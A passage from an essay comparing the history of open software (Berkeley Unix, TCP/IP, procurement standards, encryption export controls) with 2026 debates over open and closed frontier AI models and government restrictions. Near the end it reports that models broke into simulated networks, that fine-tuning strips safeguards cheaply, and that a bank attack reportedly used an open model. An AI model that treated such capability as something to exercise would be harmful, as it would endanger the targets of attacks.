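|---|---|---|
| Just after | 66% | 75-fold |
| Two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold |
| Average | 47% | 13-fold |

Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance before competition and better technology bring the price down. They warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what customers pay. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out that the study doesn't measure average prices. The bill could go up for a company that always buys the newest model or gives it longer tasks. Investors' money may be keeping some prices below cost, as one of Roodman and Bye's readers objected.

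Both models in the science example are closed and came from OpenAI, so the price of that level of performance fell about 725-fold without anyone having to release weights. Commoditization can therefore make a capability almost free without making it open. Microsoft similarly turned hypervisors into a commodity by including a closed one with Windows.

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, concludes that open models threaten closed companies less than people think, because newer closed models are also cheaper to run at any given level of capability. This is similar to Microsoft's strategy in the Linux model. But a closed company that matches the price of open models still loses the high profits it could have earned on older capabilities. Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, and concluded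 that companies would struggle to keep an advantage without continuing to improve their models.

Frontier models don't yet look like commodities. If the best models were interchangeable with free ones, customers would pay little more for them, but the usage and revenue figures from the summer of 2026 implied that closed models cost about six times as much per token as open ones. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic earns roughly $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI $6.5 million, more than any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000. That is weaker evidence, because a company can earn that much per employee and still spend nearly all of it on computing.

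For many everyday tasks, customers have already stopped paying for the best model. A company that sorts emails gains little from a model that can prove theorems, so it can choose the cheapest one that sorts reliably. Commoditization will probably keep spreading to harder tasks. It would reach the frontier if progress slowed enough for competitors to catch up, or if customers ran out of work that needed a better model.

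A sponsor could also pay to open a frontier model before then, as IBM paid for Linux, but it would cost far more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. That total, which covers serving customers as well as training, is about ten times what IBM budgeted for Linux in all of 2001. Nvidia, Amazon and Meta could afford to spend heavily on open models if they expected to earn the money back from chips, cloud services or advertising. Users would still depend on the sponsor to pay for each new model.

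## Did public funding open software, and could it open AI models?

Governments can open software by paying developers to write it, or by buying only products that follow an open standard. The US government tried both, and paying developers worked better. But the developers or their employers still had to decide to release the software.

Four of the 23 systems scored earlier came from publicly funded institutions: TCP/IP, the web's formats, the first standard web server and the Mosaic browser. All four had open interfaces when they became standard, compared with eight of the other 19. Two of the four also had fully open code, compared with four of the other 19. This is weak evidence that public funding helps. The sample is small, and Mosaic and the web servers had open interfaces largely because they used CERN's formats.

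For AI, the main obstacle is cost. Public projects have produced fully open models, but none near the frontier.

### What the Defense Department paid for

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research for the US military. In the late 1970s many of the computers at its research centres needed replacing, and the biggest expense was adapting research software to the new machines. DARPA didn't want to depend on one manufacturer, so it chose a common operating system instead of common hardware. It picked Unix, which had already been adapted to run on different computers. McKusick describes this in a chapter of DiBona, Ockman and Stone's *Open Sources*.

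Bob Fabry, a Berkeley professor, proposed to improve the university's version of Unix for DARPA's contractors and won an 18-month contract starting in April 1980. Fabry's *UNIX Project Funding Imminent* put the budget at about two thirds of a million dollars, including a computer. He expected the system to be available for a small fee to anyone with a Unix licence for the VAX, a popular minicomputer. DARPA was therefore paying for software that only AT&T's licensees could use.

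A second, two-year contract was worth almost five times as much, and half of the money went to the Unix project. DARPA wanted machines running the new system to connect easily to the ARPANET. Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), the company that had built the ARPANET, gave Berkeley an early version of its TCP/IP code. Bill Joy, who led the programming at Berkeley, built it into Unix and sped up the code. Berkeley released the result as 4.2BSD in August 1983 and issued more than 1,000 site licences within 18 months.

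In 1985 BBN complained to DARPA that Berkeley was still using the prototype, by then heavily modified, and should switch to BBN's finished code. DARPA had an army laboratory test both. BBN's code handled congested networks better but crashed under some kinds of stress, while Berkeley's passed every test, so DARPA kept Berkeley's.

### Why Berkeley released the network code

None of Berkeley's TCP/IP code came from AT&T, but Berkeley distributed it only with the rest of its Unix. Companies that sold TCP/IP products for PCs would therefore have owed AT&T a fee on every copy, so they asked Berkeley to release the code separately.

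Berkeley's June 1989 licence required no royalties and let companies keep their changes secret. Users only had to keep the copyright notices and credit the university in their documentation. Berkeley charged $1,000 for a tape, but anyone who had one could give copies away, and several large sites soon put the code online. Several hundred organizations bought the tape anyway, and the money helped pay for further work.

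DARPA's funding explains why this code existed, but not why Berkeley released it when it did. The agency had paid for the work for nine years while recipients of the code still needed AT&T's licence, and companies were the ones who asked for this to change. DARPA's funding was also about to end. Berkeley's Computer Systems Research Group wrote to Hewlett-Packard that the funding would expire on 1 April 1990 and that it expected little more.

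The much larger release of June 1991 came after that. *The 4.4BSD Operating Systems Project* (1991), a request to NASA for $100,000 from the Computer Systems Research Group, lists the group's funders as of September 1991 as Hewlett-Packard, the supercomputer maker Cray Research and the Open Software Foundation, one of the two rival Unix alliances. One of the group's stated goals was to make an advanced system "available to anyone without restrictions" from proprietary software or restrictive licences. The researchers wanted openness themselves and kept pursuing it when companies were funding them.

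### Publicly funded software that stayed closed

Other institutions restricted the use of technology they developed with public money. Federal grants supported the MIT research behind RSA encryption, so the government could use the patented method for free, but American companies couldn't. The National Science Foundation funded the centre that wrote Mosaic, but the centre charged companies for licences. Los Alamos National Laboratory developed MCNP, a program that simulates radiation, at public expense, but only approved users can get it, and they may not pass it on.

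The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets American universities own and license inventions they make with federal money, and many set up offices to earn income from them. Unlike CERN, most American universities had no duty to make their results generally available.

Public funding wasn't necessary for openness either. Linux, GCC, Git and Kubernetes were all open when they became standard, and none began as a government project. A public funder that wants open results has to require them or fund people who also want them.

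### Rules about what agencies could buy

From the late 1980s, the US government also tried to open the computer market by requiring its agencies to buy products that followed standards such as SQL for databases, POSIX for operating systems and OSI for networks.

The SQL rule worked as intended, but it did not require vendors to open their code. *FIPS PUB 127-2*, from the federal standards agency NIST, required every SQL product that the government bought to support at least the basic level of the language. Oracle's closed database was the first to pass the government's tests for one version of the standard, according to Tech Monitor. When NIST decided to stop developing tests, IBM, Informix, Oracle and Sybase urged it to stay involved. The four companies said they represented over 85 percent of the market, according to TDAN's *The Role of NIST in SQL Standardization*. The leading sellers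 of closed databases evidently did not consider a rule about interfaces a threat.

Closed systems could also satisfy the POSIX rule. Tech Monitor pointed out that the rule required only that a computer be able to offer a POSIX interface, not that anyone use it. In 1995 the Coast Guard wanted up to 25,000 networked computers with POSIX-compliant operating systems. To let more companies compete, it had not asked for Unix. Unisys won with Microsoft's Windows NT, and two losing bidders protested that NT didn't comply.

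In *C3, Inc., and Tisoft, Inc., v. General Services Administration*, Neill (1995) rejected the protests on behalf of a federal contract appeals board, noting that the basic POSIX standard defines one interface and not a whole operating system. Route Fifty's *NT is Posix-compliant, GSBCA decides; ruling raises questions* (1995) reports that NT had passed NIST's tests, although it lacked optional features such as modem controls. Microsoft then hired another company to add the POSIX commands that agencies would soon require. Route Fifty's *Microsoft aims to fix up NT for buyers of Posix* (1996) reports that the affected contracts included a $1.2 billion Air Force contract. The government had enough buying power to change what Windows could do, but it used that power to get an interface.

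The OSI rule failed. The government adopted it in February 1989 and began enforcing it in August 1990, according to *GOSIP Overview*. Agencies had to specify OSI when they bought new networks or made major upgrades. But there were few OSI products, and even an industry group set up to promote OSI had chosen TCP/IP for one of its own networks in 1987. *History of Computer Communications* quotes one of the group's researchers as saying, "I realize it may look bad." Many network administrators kept using TCP/IP, because the rule covered only what agencies bought. *GOSIP & compliance*, a message to an internet history mailing list, quotes a passage describing this resistance.

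*TCP/IP or OSI?* (1992), a NIST CSL Bulletin, reports that customers worldwide spent $1.2 billion on TCP/IP products and $550 million on OSI products in 1991. The bulletin suggests that TCP/IP sold well because suppliers could get working code without a large investment. Much of that code came from government-funded work at Berkeley, which undermined the government's own requirement that agencies buy OSI. The bulletin still advised agencies to buy OSI for new networks. NIST dropped the requirement in May 1995, in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995).

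### Berkeley's budget and the price of a frontier model

Berkeley's Computer Systems Research Group was cheap to run. In *Berkeley UNIX Project Funding Proposal*, McKusick, Karels and colleagues (1989) asked DARPA for about $1.1 million for one year, including work on security and OSI. About a year later, the group told IBM that a $490,000 grant would cover a third of its annual budget, which implies a total of roughly $1.5 million. This budget paid for four full-time researchers, one part-time programmer, two administrators and university overheads.

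Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, a frontier model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost about half a billion dollars to train. The table adjusts the older sums for inflation using American consumer prices.

| Expense | Cost at the time | Approximate cost in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's first two contracts for Berkeley's Unix, 1980 to 1983 | About $2.3 million | $8 million |
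| Berkeley's group for one year, about 1990 | About $1.5 million | $4 million |
| Training Grok 4, 2025 | About $500 million | $500 million |
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | Nearly $10 billion |

Training Grok 4 cost as much as running Berkeley's group for more than a century. Anthropic's bill, which includes serving customers, came to over $4 million an hour, about the Berkeley group's annual budget.

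Berkeley's budget understates what its software cost to develop. The group started from AT&T's code, companies donated machines, and volunteers rewrote most of the utilities, one small program at a time. People can't contribute to a half-billion-dollar training run in small, separate pieces like that.

A government could still afford to train a frontier model. CERN spends more than a billion Swiss francs a year, enough for at least two training runs at Grok 4's price. But CERN can use an accelerator for decades, whereas a government would have to pay for each new generation of models to stay at the frontier.

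### Public AI projects so far

The best-known national model is Switzerland's Apertus. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released its weights, training code and details of its training data in September 2025. Their wider research programme had 20 million Swiss francs and more than 10 million hours of GPU time. Apertus performed about as well as Llama 3, which Meta had released in 2024.

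The difference in computing power is easy to estimate. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about 5 × 10²⁶, or 80 times as many.

OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, is developing fully open models and has over 10 million GPU-hours on four public supercomputers. At a rental price of $2 an hour, those hours would cost about $20 million, whereas half a billion dollars would buy 250 million hours. The position paper *If open source is to win, it must go public* supports such projects but calls OpenEuroLLM's models so far "unremarkable" beside Qwen or DeepSeek. Europe had earlier divided its public computing time among many national projects, none of which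 had enough to train a frontier model.

Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies, started at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with $400 million in commitments. It pays for open datasets, tools and other public-interest work, but does not train its own frontier model. It hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years, about a quarter of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in three months.

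Project Tapestry, which the AI Alliance launched in spring 2026 with LeCun as its chief science adviser, is meant to reach the frontier by pooling resources. Countries, companies and research institutes would train an open base model together, and each could then adapt it to its own language, laws or industry. They would not have to hand over their data. The launch announcement gave no budget, amount of computing power or training method, but the usual method for this is federated training:

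1. Each partner gets a copy of the model.
2. It trains the copy on its own data and its own machines.
3. It sends back only the changes to the weights.
4. A coordinator averages everyone's changes, updates the shared model and starts another round.

For example, if one partner's training raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.54 and another's lowers it to 0.48, the new shared weight is 0.51.

Federated training has several drawbacks. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, and each partner may have to send that much in every round. Partners can exchange updates less often, but their copies of the model then diverge. The shared model may also memorize and repeat some of a partner's private text. Most importantly, federated training divides the cost of computing among the partners but doesn't reduce it.

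A board of representatives from the main contributors will govern Tapestry. If the project succeeds, its model would have shared governance, which today's leading open-weight models lack, but outsiders couldn't examine all the training data.

### Do open models need public infrastructure?

Joshua Tan and colleagues argue in the position paper that open models need public support even after training. Most open-source software runs on an ordinary computer, but large models need expensive chips every time someone uses them. Hosts of open models also rarely share the kind of usage data that helps companies improve closed models, and a company can stop releasing open models at any time. Tan and colleagues want governments to pay for shared computing power, data and hosting as well as training. One nonprofit already hosts Apertus for free on donated machines in several countries.

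One objection is that people prefer better models. In January 2026, users downloaded one of Meta's small Llama models 6 million times, according to the paper, compared with 170,000 times for a similar version of the fully open Olmo. Tan and colleagues reply that LAION, a nonprofit that used public supercomputers, built models for matching text with images or sound that were as good as comparable closed ones. Users downloaded one of its audio models 14 million times that month.

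LAION's success is good evidence that public computing power can produce popular open models when the task is small enough, but it doesn't show that the same approach would work for a frontier model at many times the cost. Several of the paper's authors, including Tan, who is affiliated with Current AI, work on projects that would benefit from the funding.

Mitchell Baker, a co-founder of Mozilla, is more cautious. In *Europe and Open Source AI* (Baker, 2026), she calls how to finance frontier training for public benefit a "genuinely open" question. She recommends that the EU fund only AI projects that meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, and give more money and computing time to those that share more. The EU would then avoid DARPA's position in the 1980s, when DARPA paid for code that many people couldn't use without AT&T's permission.

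Applying the same condition to government purchases would be riskier, because the leading open-weight models don't meet the definition. Agencies would have to choose among weaker models or ask for exemptions. Network administrators faced much the same choice under the OSI rule.

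## Could security restrictions keep frontier models closed?

Governments can also keep software closed, usually because they fear what enemies or criminals would do with it. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. The controls delayed its spread by several years, and the government dropped most of them in 2000.

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had banned the release of open weights, and the main American restrictions had applied to closed models. But only a few companies can build a frontier model, so a ban on releasing weights would have a better chance of working than the ban on exporting encryption did.

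### Weaker browsers for foreigners

Until the end of 1996, American law classed strong encryption as a munition, and exporters needed a State Department licence. In practice, companies could sell ordinary software abroad if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all.

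Netscape therefore made two versions of its browser. The American version could protect SSL connections with 128-bit keys, and the international version used 40-bit keys. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found the key to a message encrypted with the 40-bit version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and two larger computers. Many Americans also ended up with the weaker version, because getting the stronger one took extra steps.

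In 2015, after the rules had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak settings and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them.

Programmers also needed permission to publish encryption code. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued after the State Department refused to let him publish an encryption method called Snuffle. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) recounts the case. A district court ruled that both source code and machine code are speech under the First Amendment. In 1999 a federal appeals court agreed, but only about source code, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. The court then withdrew its opinion for a larger panel to rehear the case, and the government backed down before that panel ruled. The opinion therefore has no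 legal force, although other courts have often cited it.

### What ended the controls

The government raised the permitted key length in stages from 1996. In September 1999 it announced much looser rules, which took effect in January 2000. Companies could then sell consumer products with keys of any length to private buyers in most countries after a single government review. Developers could put open-source encryption code online if they told the government where it was.

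EFF, which represented Bernstein, credits his case with changing the rules. It probably helped, since the announcement came four months after the appeals court's decision. But commercial pressure had also been building for years. American companies were losing sales to foreign competitors. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Online shops also needed secure payments, and more than half the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to lift most of the controls.

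Open-source developers had also found ways around the rules. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, kept its encryption programs on servers outside the United States. The rules did not cover printed books, so supporters of the encryption program PGP published its source code in books, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. The controls made open encryption less convenient but never prevented it.

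### The American restrictions of 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directed the security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model is capable enough to be covered, and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before release. The scheme is formally voluntary. The administration reportedly finished the details in early August but did not publish them (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). Two months later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the scheme covers among the unknowns.

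The government had already gone beyond voluntary measures. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner, inside or outside the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). They came back on 1 July. In the meantime OpenAI, also under government pressure, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to users the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

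Critics objected to the method more than to the idea of oversight. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" and suggests that a feud between the administration and Anthropic lay behind it. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

These restrictions worked because the models were closed. Anthropic could turn Fable 5 off within hours, but nobody could have recalled an open-weight model. Governments therefore have a reason to prefer closed models, while customers, especially foreign ones, have a reason to prefer models they can run themselves.

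### Washington and Chinese open weights

American policy had been more favorable to open models. In January 2025 the Biden administration imposed export controls on the weights of the largest closed models but not on open weights, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, suggested that the United States opposed export controls on open weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

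The debate in the summer of 2026 was about foreign models entering the United States. Some officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones, and technology companies campaigned against the idea, including through the July letter. A commentary in Tech Policy Press agreed that a ban would be "a terrible idea" but argued that developers of open models, like developers of closed ones, should have to reduce foreseeable risks. By September, Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

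On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

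The companies the lawmakers investigated give some idea of how much businesses depend on Chinese models. Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them, which was built into a larger system, could take six months. It could replace most of the others more easily. Both companies run the models without paying the Chinese developers, and Airbnb's run on servers in the United States. This weakens the comparison with Huawei, because a supplier in China can't switch off a model that Airbnb already has.

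The chairmen also want a national effort to build American open-weight models, so their main objection is to Chinese control rather than openness. But they warn that anyone can use open Chinese models for hacking, and the same would be true of an equally capable American model.

### China's proposed controls

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Companies must register exports of the listed technologies until the final list takes effect.

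A large language model would be restricted if it meets any one of several tests, according to 南风窗's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), a Chinese magazine article:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights.
- It ranks among the ten most capable in the world.
- Its developer trained it on data that China classes as important.

These tests would cover most frontier models, but the proposal exempts technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the top ten but would be exempt because anyone can download it. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion weights and would not be exempt because it is closed.

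A new open release of a restricted model would still need a licence. The ministry says it will issue these licences almost automatically on application, according to 谢 and 黄's Xinhua report, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). The controls don't cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing within a week of the announcement, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

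For now, China treats openness as a reason for leniency. A government that mainly feared misuse would probably do the opposite. But officials could slow down an automatic licence without changing the law. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, written before the October proposal, describes closed-door talks in which the options included keeping the most capable future models inside China.

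### The case against releasing weights

A company that finds criminals using its hosted model can block them, retrain the model or withdraw it. Once the weights are public, it can't do any of this with copies already downloaded, and users can remove the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). The House chairmen put the cost of removing the safeguards from one Chinese model at a few thousand dollars in computing.

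That matters more as models get better at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 1 December 2026 that two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them some extra access at the start. If open models remain six or seven months behind in cyber skills, as Epoch AI estimated in October, people could download a comparable model around mid-2027.

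In September an American developer reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer may have a commercial interest in that finding, but the US standards agency NIST also rated Zhipu's model the most capable open one for cyber work. The chairmen add that an attacker broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, reportedly using an open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model, though the attacks might have succeeded without it.

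Biology is a greater worry because a mistake could kill many more people. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed between June and August 2025 that their models often exceeded human experts' knowledge. Someone making a weapon would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so expert-level answers may add less danger than they seem to.

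### The case for releasing them

Defenders need capable models too, and closed ones may refuse to help, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the July break-in. A hospital or bank may also not want to send details of its security weaknesses to an outside supplier.

Supporters of release also argue that an American company protects very little by withholding a model if attackers can already download a similar one from Zhipu. According to a commentary in Just Security, shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China, and would lead governments, universities and start-ups elsewhere to build on Chinese models.

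The third argument is that secrecy has a poor record in the history of software. Designers of encryption keep only the key secret, because they assume that attackers will learn the method. The US government ignored this principle in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with a secret method and gave the authorities a way to listen in. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to defeat the listening feature. Public code can also have serious faults. Heartbleed, a flaw in the open-source software OpenSSL that exposed passwords, went unnoticed for about two years before researchers found it in 2014.

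This history supports open weights less than their advocates suggest. Openness makes software safer when someone reads the code, reports a fault and everyone installs the correction. Nobody can read weights that way, and the main danger is that a model works well for an attacker, which correcting the model's code would not fix. The argument that defenders need access is stronger because it doesn't depend on the software analogy, but it is compatible with delaying release. Withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders about five months to repair the weaknesses such models find before a comparable open model appeared.

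### How far encryption is a guide

| | Encryption in the 1990s | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What governments restricted | Exports of strong encryption, including source code online | In the United States, access to certain closed models; in China, under the proposal, transfers of the strongest models abroad |
| Substitutes abroad | Many, and equally good | Chinese open models, some months behind |
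| Possible harm | Criminals and foreign governments hide their messages | Attackers break into systems or get help with biological weapons |

Bernstein's argument may not protect weights. Rozenshtein thinks it doesn't, because people use source code to explain ideas, whereas weights are billions of numbers that serve mainly as instructions for a machine. He allows that a ban might still violate the rights of people who want to use a model. Another commentary in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but wants any licensing system to include protections for speech.

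Encryption and frontier models could also cause different kinds of harm. Strong encryption mostly protects people, including from the attacks that worry governments today, and authorities objected that it protected criminals too. A model that can break into a company's network is useful for both attack and defence, so lifting the controls on encryption sets no clear precedent for releasing such a model.

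The biggest problem with the comparison is that frontier models are harder to replace than encryption software. Two programmers in Australia could write a free version of SSL, so no single government could control the supply. Few organizations can afford to train a frontier model, and the chips come from a few companies. Khawam argues that export controls can still work on AI if governments apply them at the right points, and chips are an obvious one. Most of the strongest open models come from China, so much of the supply now depends on Beijing's licences. If the United States and China both stopped new releases, developers elsewhere would struggle to replace them. People would keep the weights they had already downloaded, but at the current rate of progress those would soon be far behind the frontier.
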